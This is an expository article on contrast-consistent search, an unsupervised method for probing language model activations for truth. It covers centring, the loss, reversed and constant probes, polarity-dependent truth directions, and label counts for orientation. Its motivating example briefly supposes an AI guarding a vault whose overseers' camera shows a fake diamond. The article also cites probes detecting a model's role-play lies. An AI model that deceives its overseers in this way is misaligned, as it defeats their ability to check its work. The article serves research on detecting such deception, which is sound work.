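# Degenerate solutions of contrast-consistent search and what a few labels can repair

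## How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding which answers to yes-no questions a language model represents as true. It uses the model's internal activations and needs no labelled answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and tested it on six models.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a passage, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a probability, such as the probability that the passage is true. Researchers usually train a probe on many passages labeled with the right answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead trains it without labels, using the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

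Burns and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need to be given correct answers, because the usual sources of answers, people and the model's own output, can both be wrong. A model trained to imitate human writing also picks up human misconceptions. A model trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. A bigger model would probably not help, because the problem lies in the training objective rather than the model's ability. But distinguishing true from false statements is useful for predicting text, so a model might encode the distinction in its activations even when its output is false.

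CCS relies on three assumptions that may not hold, which Burns and colleagues state openly. The model must be able to evaluate the statement, it must actually do so while processing it, and the result must lie along a direction in the activations that a probe with access to labels could have found. CCS attempts the ordinary case of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had posed a year earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they asked for a training method that works even in the worst case.

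### From a question to a pair of vectors

Contrast-consistent search starts with a list of yes-no questions. Each question gets two texts that answer it in opposite ways, which form a contrast pair. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but nobody has to know which to write them. Any two answers that exclude each other will work, so the texts for a film review can use "positive" and "negative" instead.

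The model then processes each text separately, and the experimenter records the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) in one layer. This gives two vectors per question, φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

These vectors differ in an obvious and useless way, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) treats this difference in wording as the most salient one in the pairs, where the salience of a feature is how much of the variation in the activations it accounts for. A search for a direction that separates the two halves of each pair would find the wording first. So before any training, CCS subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the mean of all the "No" texts from each "No" text:

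x⁺ = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and x⁻ = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

This step is called centring, and from here on x⁺ and x⁻ stand for the centred vectors. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but they report that rescaling matters less than centring.

To see what centring does, suppose each activation is a single number instead of a vector. It is +5 for a text ending in "Yes" and −5 for one ending in "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. The "Yes" texts then have activations of 6 or 4, and the "No" texts −4 or −6. If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the two means are 5 and −5. Subtracting each group's mean leaves +1 for every true text and −1 for every false one, whichever word it ends in.

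It matters that "Yes" is the right answer to only half the questions. If it were the right answer to all of them, every "Yes" text would sit at 6 and every "No" text at −6, and subtracting the means would leave only zeros. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets, which takes labels, or at least some knowledge of how the answers divide. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained CCS on unbalanced sets of proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did much worse than on a balanced set, as the arithmetic predicts. When every solution was wrong, it did about as well as on a balanced set or better, which the arithmetic does not predict and the researchers did not expect. Presumably real activations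 encode truth more strongly for some questions than for others, and centring removes only the average.

### The probe, the loss and the prediction

The probe is a linear map followed by a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here θ is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a single constant. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training looks for the θ and b that make the following quantity, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

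(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Without the second term, a probe that returned 0.5 for every text would achieve zero loss.

If a pair has p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the probabilities add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the pair contributes 0.05 in total. A pair with 0.6 and 0.4 is consistent but contributes 0.16, because both probabilities are close to 0.5. At 0.9 and 0.2, the loss rises at a rate of 0.2 as p⁺ grows and at a rate of 0.6 as p⁻ grows. If the two could move freely, a step downhill would lower both of them, p⁻ three times as fast. They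 cannot, because the same θ and b determine the probabilities for every pair in the dataset. Without that constraint, the search would not find anything general.

The confidence loss rewards probabilities near zero but not probabilities near one. A pair with both outputs at 0 has a total loss of 1, while a pair with both outputs at 1 has a total loss of 2, though the two mistakes mirror each other. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this with a version that squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The symmetric version lowers the worked pair's confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01.

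Once training is over, there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They agree only as far as the probe is consistent, so CCS takes their average:

½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

For the worked pair, this average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes" if outputs above 0.5 mean "true". The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "true", and Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

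Gradient descent changes θ and b in small steps that lower the loss, and the result can depend on their starting values. Burns and colleagues therefore trained ten times, each time starting from a random θ of length one and making 1,000 passes over the data. They kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

The effect of the starting point varies greatly between datasets. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starts. On statements about which country a city is in, every run reached 99% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the start. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss is a good rule only to the extent that low-loss probes track truth, and most of the later criticism of CCS is about how loosely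 they do.

### The original results

The 2022 experiments covered six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 if it had only that many, then trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

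Across the other five models, CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%. The main comparison was with zero-shot answering, which gives the model the question without worked examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. This reached 62.8%, or 67.2% after calibration, which shifts the threshold so that half of the answers come out each way. A supervised probe, trained with the labels, reached 83.7%. CCS beat the calibrated baseline by four points, about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the supervised probe.

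CCS's advantage varied widely by model. On T5, it was almost 13 points ahead of calibrated zero-shot answers (71.5% against 58.8%), and on RoBERTa it was two points behind. CCS was also less sensitive than the zero-shot method to the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points against 6.1.

Burns and colleagues also tested CCS in the situation it was meant for, where the model's output is a poor guide to the truth. When they put a string of absurdly wrong answers before the questions, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the model, so the drop may have happened just because the prefix was strange. DeBERTa without the extra training that makes its outputs usable for classification is a cleaner case. On Amazon reviews,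 a zero-shot method adapted to that model got 71.6%, and CCS got 93.7%.

All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package with the original algorithm and improved variants. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements in model output, includes CCS with the same loss, restarts and averaging rule, and uses labels only to decide whether a high score means true or false.

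Newer results are more mixed. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS usually does better than chance on questions with no preceding text, but usually worse than chance on questions relevant to a long conversation the model has just processed. Canavan and colleagues ran three kinds of stress test on CCS and a range of other methods and found none reliable on any of them.

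### A simpler rival

Burns and colleagues also described a method that doesn't use the loss, called contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component (CRC-TPC). It keeps the contrast pairs and the centring, takes the difference x⁺ − x⁻ for each question, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. Questions whose difference falls on one side of zero along that direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. In the one-number example above, the difference is +2 when "Yes" is right and −2 when "No" is right, so the sign alone gives the answer.

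CRC-TPC reached 70.1% in the same experiments, 1.1 points short of CCS. (A variant that looks for a direction with two separate clusters reached 70.2%.) A short calculation makes the closeness less surprising. For any direction w, the variance of the differences is

Var(w·x⁺) + Var(w·x⁻) − 2 Cov(w·x⁺, w·x⁻)

The two variances are large when texts lie far from zero along w, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The covariance is strongly negative when the two halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which is roughly what the consistency loss rewards. Schouten and Bloem give this decomposition and credit it to Nora Belrose and others. It suggests that CCS depends mostly on the contrast pairs and the centring, and that the particular loss adds little.

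CCS and CRC-TPC sometimes give very different results. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, CRC-TPC fell to 51% on the statements about cities, while the median CCS run scored 98%. The second principal component scored 97%, so the activations did contain a direction for truth, but they varied more along another direction.

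### Three failures, and labels one can trust

Both methods search for a direction that places the two halves of each pair far apart and on opposite sides. Neither method's criterion refers to truth, but the hope is that the direction tracks it. The search can fail in three ways. It can return the correct probe with its sign reversed, which gives high probabilities to false statements and low ones to true statements. It can return an uninformative probe, which gives every text the same probability or every question the same answer. It can also return a probe for another feature of the questions, such as whether a character in the prompt liked the film.

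An obvious remedy is to add a few labels, but they have to be trusted ones, since the method was motivated by doubts about labels. A trusted label is a true-or-false answer that the people supervising the model have good reason to believe because they can check it, as they can for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?". Feeling sure of an answer is not enough, because people also feel sure of common misconceptions.

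People may be able to label only easy questions reliably. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. When the system carries out simple plans, people can follow each step and say confidently whether the diamond is still there. Once its plans become too complicated to follow, the camera may show a fake diamond or a false picture, and people's labels will often be wrong. Collecting more of these labels would not help, because a probe that fitted them would also learn the mistakes.

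Canavan and colleagues use this division in their experiments. A method may use labels for an easy task, here statements about which of two numbers is larger, but not for the hard task it is tested on. Training on the easy task in the hope that the result carries over to the hard one is called easy-to-hard generalization.

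## The search does not say which answers are true

Of the three failures, the reversed probe takes the fewest trusted labels to repair. It is built into the method, because every CCS probe has a counterpart that gives the opposite answer to every question at the same or nearly the same loss.

### Turning a probe upside down

The sigmoid has the property σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If θ and b both change sign, θ·x + b becomes −(θ·x + b), and every probability p turns into 1 − p. The consistency loss of a pair, which was (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², becomes

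((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

This is the same number. The estimated probability that the answer is "Yes", which was ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), becomes

½((1 − p⁺) + p⁻) = 1 − ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

An estimate of 0.85 turns into 0.15, so "Yes" turns into "No", and the same happens for every question.

The constant b does not affect the answers, which depend only on the direction of θ. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the estimate exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Because the sigmoid is increasing and b cancels, this happens exactly when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive.

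The confidence loss is slightly more complicated. Where the original version squared the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, it now squares the smaller of 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is one minus the larger of the old probabilities. The two values agree only if the smaller and the larger probability add up to one, so only if p⁺ + p⁻ = 1 (or in the extreme case where one probability is 0 and the other is 1, which also adds up to one). In general the original loss minus the reversed loss is

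(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)(1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|)

Reversing the probe changes the pair 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, and the confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, a drop of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The symmetric version of the loss never changes, because it takes the smallest of four numbers and reversing the probe only reorders them. Farquhar and colleagues prove this invariance as a special case of a broader lemma.

The asymmetry left in the original loss does not favour the right orientation, meaning the right choice of which side of the probe's output stands for "true". The loss penalises high probabilities more than low ones, regardless of the texts' content. It depends only on the sum of the two probabilities and the size of the gap between them, and both stay the same if p⁺ and p⁻ trade places, as they do when the answer changes.

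Another way to reverse the answers is to change the sign of θ and leave b as it is. If the two halves of each centred pair are mirror images (x⁻ = −x⁺), as in the one-number example, this swaps p⁺ and p⁻, which reverses every answer and leaves even the original loss exactly the same. Real activations are not perfect mirror images, so the loss changes slightly, but that change comes from how the activations happen to spread around their mean.

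Restarting the search does not show which answers are true. With the symmetric loss and b starting at zero, runs that start from θ and −θ mirror each other at every step and end with opposite answers. If the starting points are spread evenly over all directions, half of the runs end with one set of answers and half with the reverse. CRC-TPC has the same limitation, because the variance along a direction w equals the variance along −w.

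### What the better of two orientations hides

Published evaluations mostly avoid this problem. Burns and colleagues, Fry and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues all score each probe by the better of its two orientations, which Farquhar and colleagues call "truth-disambiguation". This is a fair test of whether a direction separates right answers from wrong ones. But a probe that gets 71% of the questions wrong also scores 71%, and someone without labels could not tell it from a probe that gets 71% right.

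Reporting the better of a probe's two orientations also inflates the scores of useless probes. Most test sets in the original experiments have 400 questions. A probe that answers them by flipping a coin has a mean accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/400) = 2.5 points. Choosing the better orientation adds the average distance from 50%, which for a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the probe scores about 52% on average. On COPA, the dataset with only 200 test questions, it would score almost 53%. For a probe that is right 60% of the time, the bias almost disappears because the wrong orientation almost never scores higher.

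Coin flips shift accuracy by only two points, but they are the mildest case. A probe with random weights tends to be right or wrong on many questions together, so its accuracy can be well above or well below 50%. Fry and colleagues tested random probes on five datasets, with activations from GPT-Neo, DeBERTa, and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA. Random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, and CCS averaged 71.1%. On GPT-Neo, the random probes did slightly better than CCS, at 56.0% against 55.1%.

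Without a choice of orientation, the random probes would average 50%, because θ and −θ are equally likely and their accuracies add up to 100%. All 14 points above 50% must therefore come from using labels to pick the better orientation. Those 14 points are about two thirds of CCS's lead over chance in the same experiment, so 50% is the wrong baseline for scores computed this way.

The rule also weakens one of the original work's more encouraging results. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others, and the probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They took this as evidence that models may represent truth similarly across many tasks. But they describe making the better-of-two choice for each test set. If they did so here too, the side of the probe that meant "true" for film reviews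 could have meant "false" for news topics without lowering the score.

### A remedy without labels

Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose the orientation without labels, though they report no test of it. If the probe separates true from false, then of two statements that fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other is false. Their conjunction ("A and B") must then be false, and their disjunction ("A or B") must be true. One can run these compound statements through the model and label the side where the conjunction lands "false".

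This works because swapping true and false changes how "and" behaves but not how "not" behaves. If every true statement were relabelled as false and vice versa, a statement and its negation would still have opposite labels. But "A and B" would be labelled true whenever either part was, which is how "or" behaves.

The remedy needs several things to hold:

- The probe must track truth, apart from its orientation, well enough for the two statements to have opposite truth values.
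- The model must work out whether the compound statement is true.
- It must represent the result along the same direction as for simple statements.

The first premise can often fail. If a probe is 71% accurate on a balanced set and its errors are independent, two statements it puts on opposite sides have opposite truth values only 59% of the time. Their conjunction is still false 79% of the time, because it is also false when both statements are false. For pairs picked at random the figure is 75%, so one compound statement is weak evidence. But unlabelled statements are easy to get, and a vote over hundreds of compound statements could be reliable.

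The other two premises have some support. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of supervised probe on simple statements, using Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. All four did better than chance on both, and on several topics they did notably better on conjunctions. The test statements combined easy facts about topics such as cities and chemical symbols, so the result is little evidence of how probes would do on statements that are hard for the model.

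If the conjunctions become contrast pairs of their own, the right answer to nearly all of them is "No", and centring can fail on such an unbalanced set. Adding an equal number of disjunctions, for which the right answer is mostly "Yes", would restore the balance.

A more basic limit is that the procedure can choose which side of a probe to call true for any logically coherent feature, not only for truth. Let g(x) be 1 if some feature counts the statement x as true and 0 if not, and suppose that g counts a conjunction as true only when it counts both parts as true. If x and x′ fall on opposite sides of a probe for g, then g(x and x′) = 0, and the procedure correctly finds the side that g counts as false. This argument also works if g tracks what a flat-earther believes or what holds in a novel. If the probe has picked up the flat-earther's beliefs, the procedure will label those beliefs as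 true.

### How many labels an orientation takes

With trusted labels the procedure is simpler. Run the probe on k labelled questions, keep it as it is if it gets more than half of them right, and reverse it otherwise. Let α be the probe's accuracy when correctly oriented, and let k be odd so that there are no ties. If the labelled questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, the vote goes wrong with probability

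Σ C(k, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over all i below k/2

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of k. Take a probe with α = 0.71, about the average accuracy of CCS in the original experiments, and five labels. The chances that it gets none, one or two of them right are 0.2%, 2.5% and 12.3%, which add up to 15%. For a probe with α = 0.95 the total is about 0.1%.

| Accuracy when correctly oriented | Error with 1 label | Error with 5 labels | Error with 15 labels | Upper bound for 15 labels |
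|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 21% | 74% |
| 71% | 29% | 15% | 4.1% | 27% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.0001% | 0.2% |

The last column comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent observations, which bounds the error by exp(−2k(α − ½)²). The bound is loose, since it requires 53 labels to guarantee an error below 1% for the 71% probe, while the exact formula gives 29. It is still a good guide to how the number of labels grows. That number rises with the inverse square of the probe's distance from 50% accuracy, so a probe half as far from 50% needs about four times as many labels.

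If the orientation is wrong, the 71% probe scores 29%. With five labels its expected accuracy is 0.85 × 71% + 0.15 × 29%, or about 65%. With fifteen it is about 69%. In the original experiments the calibrated zero-shot answers, which need no orientation, averaged 67.2%. If CCS had scored 71% on every dataset, five labels per dataset would not have been enough to keep its expected accuracy above that. The loss would be smaller if 71% is an average over very good and useless probes, since five labels are almost always enough to orient the good ones correctly, and the useless ones score about 50% either way.

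These labels settle only which way round the probe goes. Establishing that it follows truth and not some other feature takes more of them.

### When one orientation is not enough

Each probe so far has had a single right orientation, but some directions in a model's activations separate true from false statements very well in two groups of statements, with the true statements on one side in the first group and on the other side in the second.

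Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied this with statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the classes of animals. They added a negated version of each statement by inserting "not", fed the statements one at a time to the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12. They then fitted every activation with the formula

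activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

Here μ is the mean for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is the statement's polarity, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. (The letter s replaces the paper's p because p already stands for a probability here.) The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that depends on polarity.

The product τ·s is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So t_P tracks whether the statement without the "not" is true, which here means whether the city is in the country.

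Along a probe direction θ, true and false statements are separated by 2(θ·t_G + θ·t_P) if they are affirmative and by 2(θ·t_G − θ·t_P) if they are negated. These separations have opposite signs whenever |θ·t_P| > |θ·t_G|. True statements then score higher than false ones in one group and lower in the other, so neither orientation of the probe is right for both.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions, t_G and t_P, on topics left out of the fitting. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. AUROC was close to 1 along t_G for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

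On an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements, a perfect t_P probe would score 50% in either orientation, so it would look uninformative under the better-of-two rule. Choosing the orientation with labels from affirmative statements alone would make the probe get every negated statement wrong.

Whether CCS can find t_P depends on how the contrast pairs are made. If a pair consists of a statement and its negation, τ and s both change sign between the halves, so τ·s stays the same. The t_P part is therefore the same in both halves, and the consistency loss penalises it. If both halves are affirmative, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", the t_G and t_P parts both change sign, and the loss cannot separate them.

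Bürger and colleagues tested CCS with the safer kind of pair. CCS reached 84.8% accuracy on held-out topics, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over 20 training runs, while logistic regression with labels reached 94.6%. On 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model produced in role-playing scenarios, CCS reached 73 ± 12%, logistic regression reached 79 ± 8%, and the researchers' own method, which fits t_G explicitly, reached 93.8%. Given how the pairs were built, polarity probably does not explain CCS's lower accuracy here.

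The direction from false to true can reverse between two groups of statements even if neither group uses the word "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" and 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y", with numbers between 51 and 99. They plotted the activations of three LLaMA-2 models along the two directions of greatest variance. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in both groups, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction. The 7B model's activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.

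Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature such as "close association" could produce these reversals. Beijing and China are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. The log probability that the 70B model assigns to a text behaves similarly. It correlates with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. For Spanish words the figures are 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns France the highest probability of any country.

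Schouten and Bloem found much the same structure in Llama-2-7b without using truth labels. They took four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and looked for the directions in which the versions contrast most. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether they named the right country, and the third by whether they contained "not".

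Later work suggests that these reversals depend on the model and layer. Bao and colleagues trained supervised probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, for six topics and eight Llama models. They counted a probe as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, which is only chance level. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The four kinds of probe differed little on the stronger models, so a more elaborate probe would probably not have helped on the weaker ones.

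Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct layer by layer. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but this failure disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, and after that t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing rather than a universal property. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then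 perpendicular, then aligned.

A reversal between affirmative and negated statements is less likely with a capable model and a middle or late layer, and labels can check for it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this directly by writing each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and computing the average difference between true and false activations separately for each polarity. Adding the two differences gives the general direction, and subtracting one from the other gives the polarity direction. For CCS, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes two metrics for whether a trained probe stays consistent when a statement is rephrased with the opposite polarity.

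Each group that may have its own orientation needs its own labels, and the total number of labels needed grows a little faster than the number of groups. With 15 labels per group, a probe with 71% accuracy has a 4.1% chance of being oriented wrongly in any one group, but across ten groups the chance of at least one mistake is 34%. Bringing that below 5% takes 35 labels per group, or 350 in all. For a probe with 95% accuracy, five labels per group are enough.

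The count also holds only if somebody knows what the groups are. Negation is visible in the text, but other divisions may not be. Farquhar and colleagues had to allow for this in an experiment with prompts about a character named Alice, who classifies texts correctly except when they are about companies. They oriented each probe using only labels from the other topics, because labels from the company questions could have flipped the orientation and made it hard to see which topics the probe got wrong.

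They could do this because they had labels for every topic and had introduced the division themselves. When people can label only the easy questions, they have to assume that the same orientation holds for the hard ones.

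## Probes that give every question the same answer or no answer

Choosing the right orientation doesn't help if the probe treats every question alike. A constant-probability solution gives every text the same probability, such as 0.5, so it favours neither "Yes" nor "No". A constant-answer solution confidently gives every question the same answer. The CCS loss discourages constant-probability solutions, whose loss is always at least 0.20, but a constant-answer solution can have a loss of zero, just like a perfect truth probe. CCS relies on centring to exclude constant-answer solutions.

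### The same probability for every text

Each term of the loss has a trivial solution if used alone. The consistency loss is zero when every text gets 0.5, which a probe achieves with θ = 0 and b = 0. The confidence loss is zero when every text gets 0, which a probe approaches as b becomes more negative. Burns and colleagues therefore add the two losses. They also read the confidence loss as a version of the principle that every statement is either true or false, but this loss is also zero when a probe labels both statements in every pair false with certainty.

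With both losses in place, a probe that gives every text the probability k has a loss of

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

The loss for a probe that always gives the same probability k is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. At k = 0.5 it is 0.25, and at k = 0 it is 1. The best constant is therefore slightly closer to "false" than to "true". Farquhar and colleagues, who credit Fabien Roger with the observation, see no reason to want this bias. Their symmetric confidence loss removes it, giving two equally good constants at 0.4 and 0.6. The loss at both is still 0.20, so the correction does not penalize the best constant probe any more than the original loss did.

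Training is unlikely to get stuck at a constant. Suppose the probe starts at 0.5 and gives one half of each pair 0.5 + ε and the other half 0.5 − ε. The two still add up to one, and the loss falls from 0.25 to (0.5 − ε)². A contrast of ε = 0.06 is already enough to beat the best constant. Nor does it help to start from 0.4. If the two halves get k + ε and k − ε, and k takes its best value for each ε, the loss is

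0.20 × (1 − 2ε)²

which falls steadily from 0.20 to zero as the contrast grows. It doesn't matter which half gets the higher probability, because the confidence loss always takes the smaller one.

Real activations behave in the same way. Start from θ = 0 with every output at k, then take a small step to some other θ. To a first approximation, the average loss changes by

−k²(1 − k) × mean of |θ·(x⁺ − x⁻)|

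The midpoints of the pairs drop out because centring makes them average to zero. So the loss falls in every direction along which the two halves of at least one pair differ. A full collapse requires pairs with no usable contrast, which almost never happens with a real language model. But the formula applies to any difference between the halves, including noise, so a loss below 0.20 is not evidence that a probe has found truth.

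### Outputs near 0.5 can still give the right answers

Some CCS probes return values close to 0.5 for nearly every question, but they can still be accurate. Fry and colleagues trained CCS on UnifiedQA's activations for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-no questions about a passage. They trained one probe on the encoder, which reads the input, and another on the decoder, which writes the output. The decoder probe's outputs clustered tightly around 0.5, yet its accuracy was 97.8%. The encoder probe's outputs were much further from 0.5, but its accuracy was only 52.3%, below the 60.5% average for random probes. The encoder's activations did contain the answers, since a supervised probe reached 88.8% on them.

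Because the answer depends only on which text gets the higher probability, a pair with 0.501 and 0.499 gets the same answer as a pair with 0.99 and 0.01. Fry and colleagues suggest no longer interpreting the outputs as probabilities. They show the mismatch for one model on one dataset, but that is enough reason not to discard a probe just because its outputs are close to 0.5.

Outputs can end up near 0.5 when the two halves of each pair lie close together compared with the distances between pairs. Suppose that each pair's midpoint along θ is at +10 or −10, with the two halves 1 to either side. The sigmoid turns the values of a pair at +10, which are 11 and 9, into probabilities very close to 1, and those of a pair at −10 into probabilities close to 0. The consistency loss is about 1 for both pairs. If θ becomes 250 times shorter, the upper pair gets 0.511 and 0.509 and the lower one 0.491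 and 0.489. The consistency loss almost vanishes and the total loss falls from about 1.5 to 0.25, but the probe's answers do not change.

Fry and colleagues argue that the CCS loss rewards a balance between separating the two halves of each pair and keeping the midpoints near zero, because midpoints far from zero push both outputs towards the same extreme. To test this, they designed a loss that refers to midpoints and differences directly. They fixed the length of θ at one, which excludes the solution θ = 0, and minimised

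λ × mean of (θ·(x⁺ + x⁻))² − (1 − λ) × mean of (θ·(x⁺ − x⁻))²

The number λ sets how much weight the new loss gives to keeping the midpoints near zero. The values that best reproduced the direction found by CCS were all 0.9 or higher, which suggests that CCS gives much more weight to the midpoints than to separating the two halves. That weighting can reduce accuracy, as on the BoolQ encoder, where ignoring the midpoints by setting λ to 0 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 78.3%. Across all the models and datasets, the new loss averaged 75.6% with λ tuned for accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS. The tuning used labels for the whole training set, so the comparison favours the new loss, though Fry and colleagues think a few labels per dataset might be enough to tune λ.

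### Removing half of the loss

If the confidence loss were there only to prevent a constant 0.5, any other way of preventing it should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem tested this on Llama-2-7b, using the symmetric confidence loss and a probe without the constant b. Such a probe returns 0.5 for every training text if θ has zero length or is at right angles to all of the training activations. A dataset often has fewer texts than an activation has numbers, so there are many such directions.

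They blocked the first route by fixing the length of θ at one, and the second by removing the directions in which the training activations do not vary. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 30 random starts on five datasets where ordinary CCS works well.

| Training objective | Number comparisons | Spanish words | Cities | Amazon reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses (CCS) | 100 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 87 |
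| Confidence loss only | 100 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 81 |
| Consistency loss only | 66 | 64 | 70 | 67 | 60 |
| Consistency loss only, θ of length one | 62 | 66 | 72 | 65 | 61 |
| Consistency loss only, unused directions removed | 65 | 65 | 77 | 72 | 63 |
| Consistency loss only, both changes | 59 | 74 | 67 | 64 | 58 |
| Both losses, both changes | 100 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 87 |

Without the confidence loss, mean accuracy over the five datasets fell from 96% to 65%, and blocking both routes left it at 64%. Random probes scored about the same in Fry and colleagues' experiments, although the models and datasets were different. Without the consistency loss, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

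The two blocks probably fail because they exclude only an exact constant. In many of the remaining directions, the activations vary so little that every output is close to 0.5. The two probabilities then add up to almost one for any pair of texts. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a small consistency loss is meaningful only relative to how much the activations vary along θ, and that the confidence loss helps by pulling the probe towards directions with high variance.

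The confidence loss alone gave good results partly because the probe had no bias term b. With centred activations and no b, the values of θ·x average zero, so no θ can push every text to probability 0. A standard CCS probe has a b, so it could give every text probability 0 if trained on the confidence loss alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the standard probe would work without the consistency loss.

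### The same answer to every question

If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every pair, the probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both losses are zero even though the probe classifies every answer as "Yes". Both losses are also zero for the opposite probe, which classifies every answer as "No".

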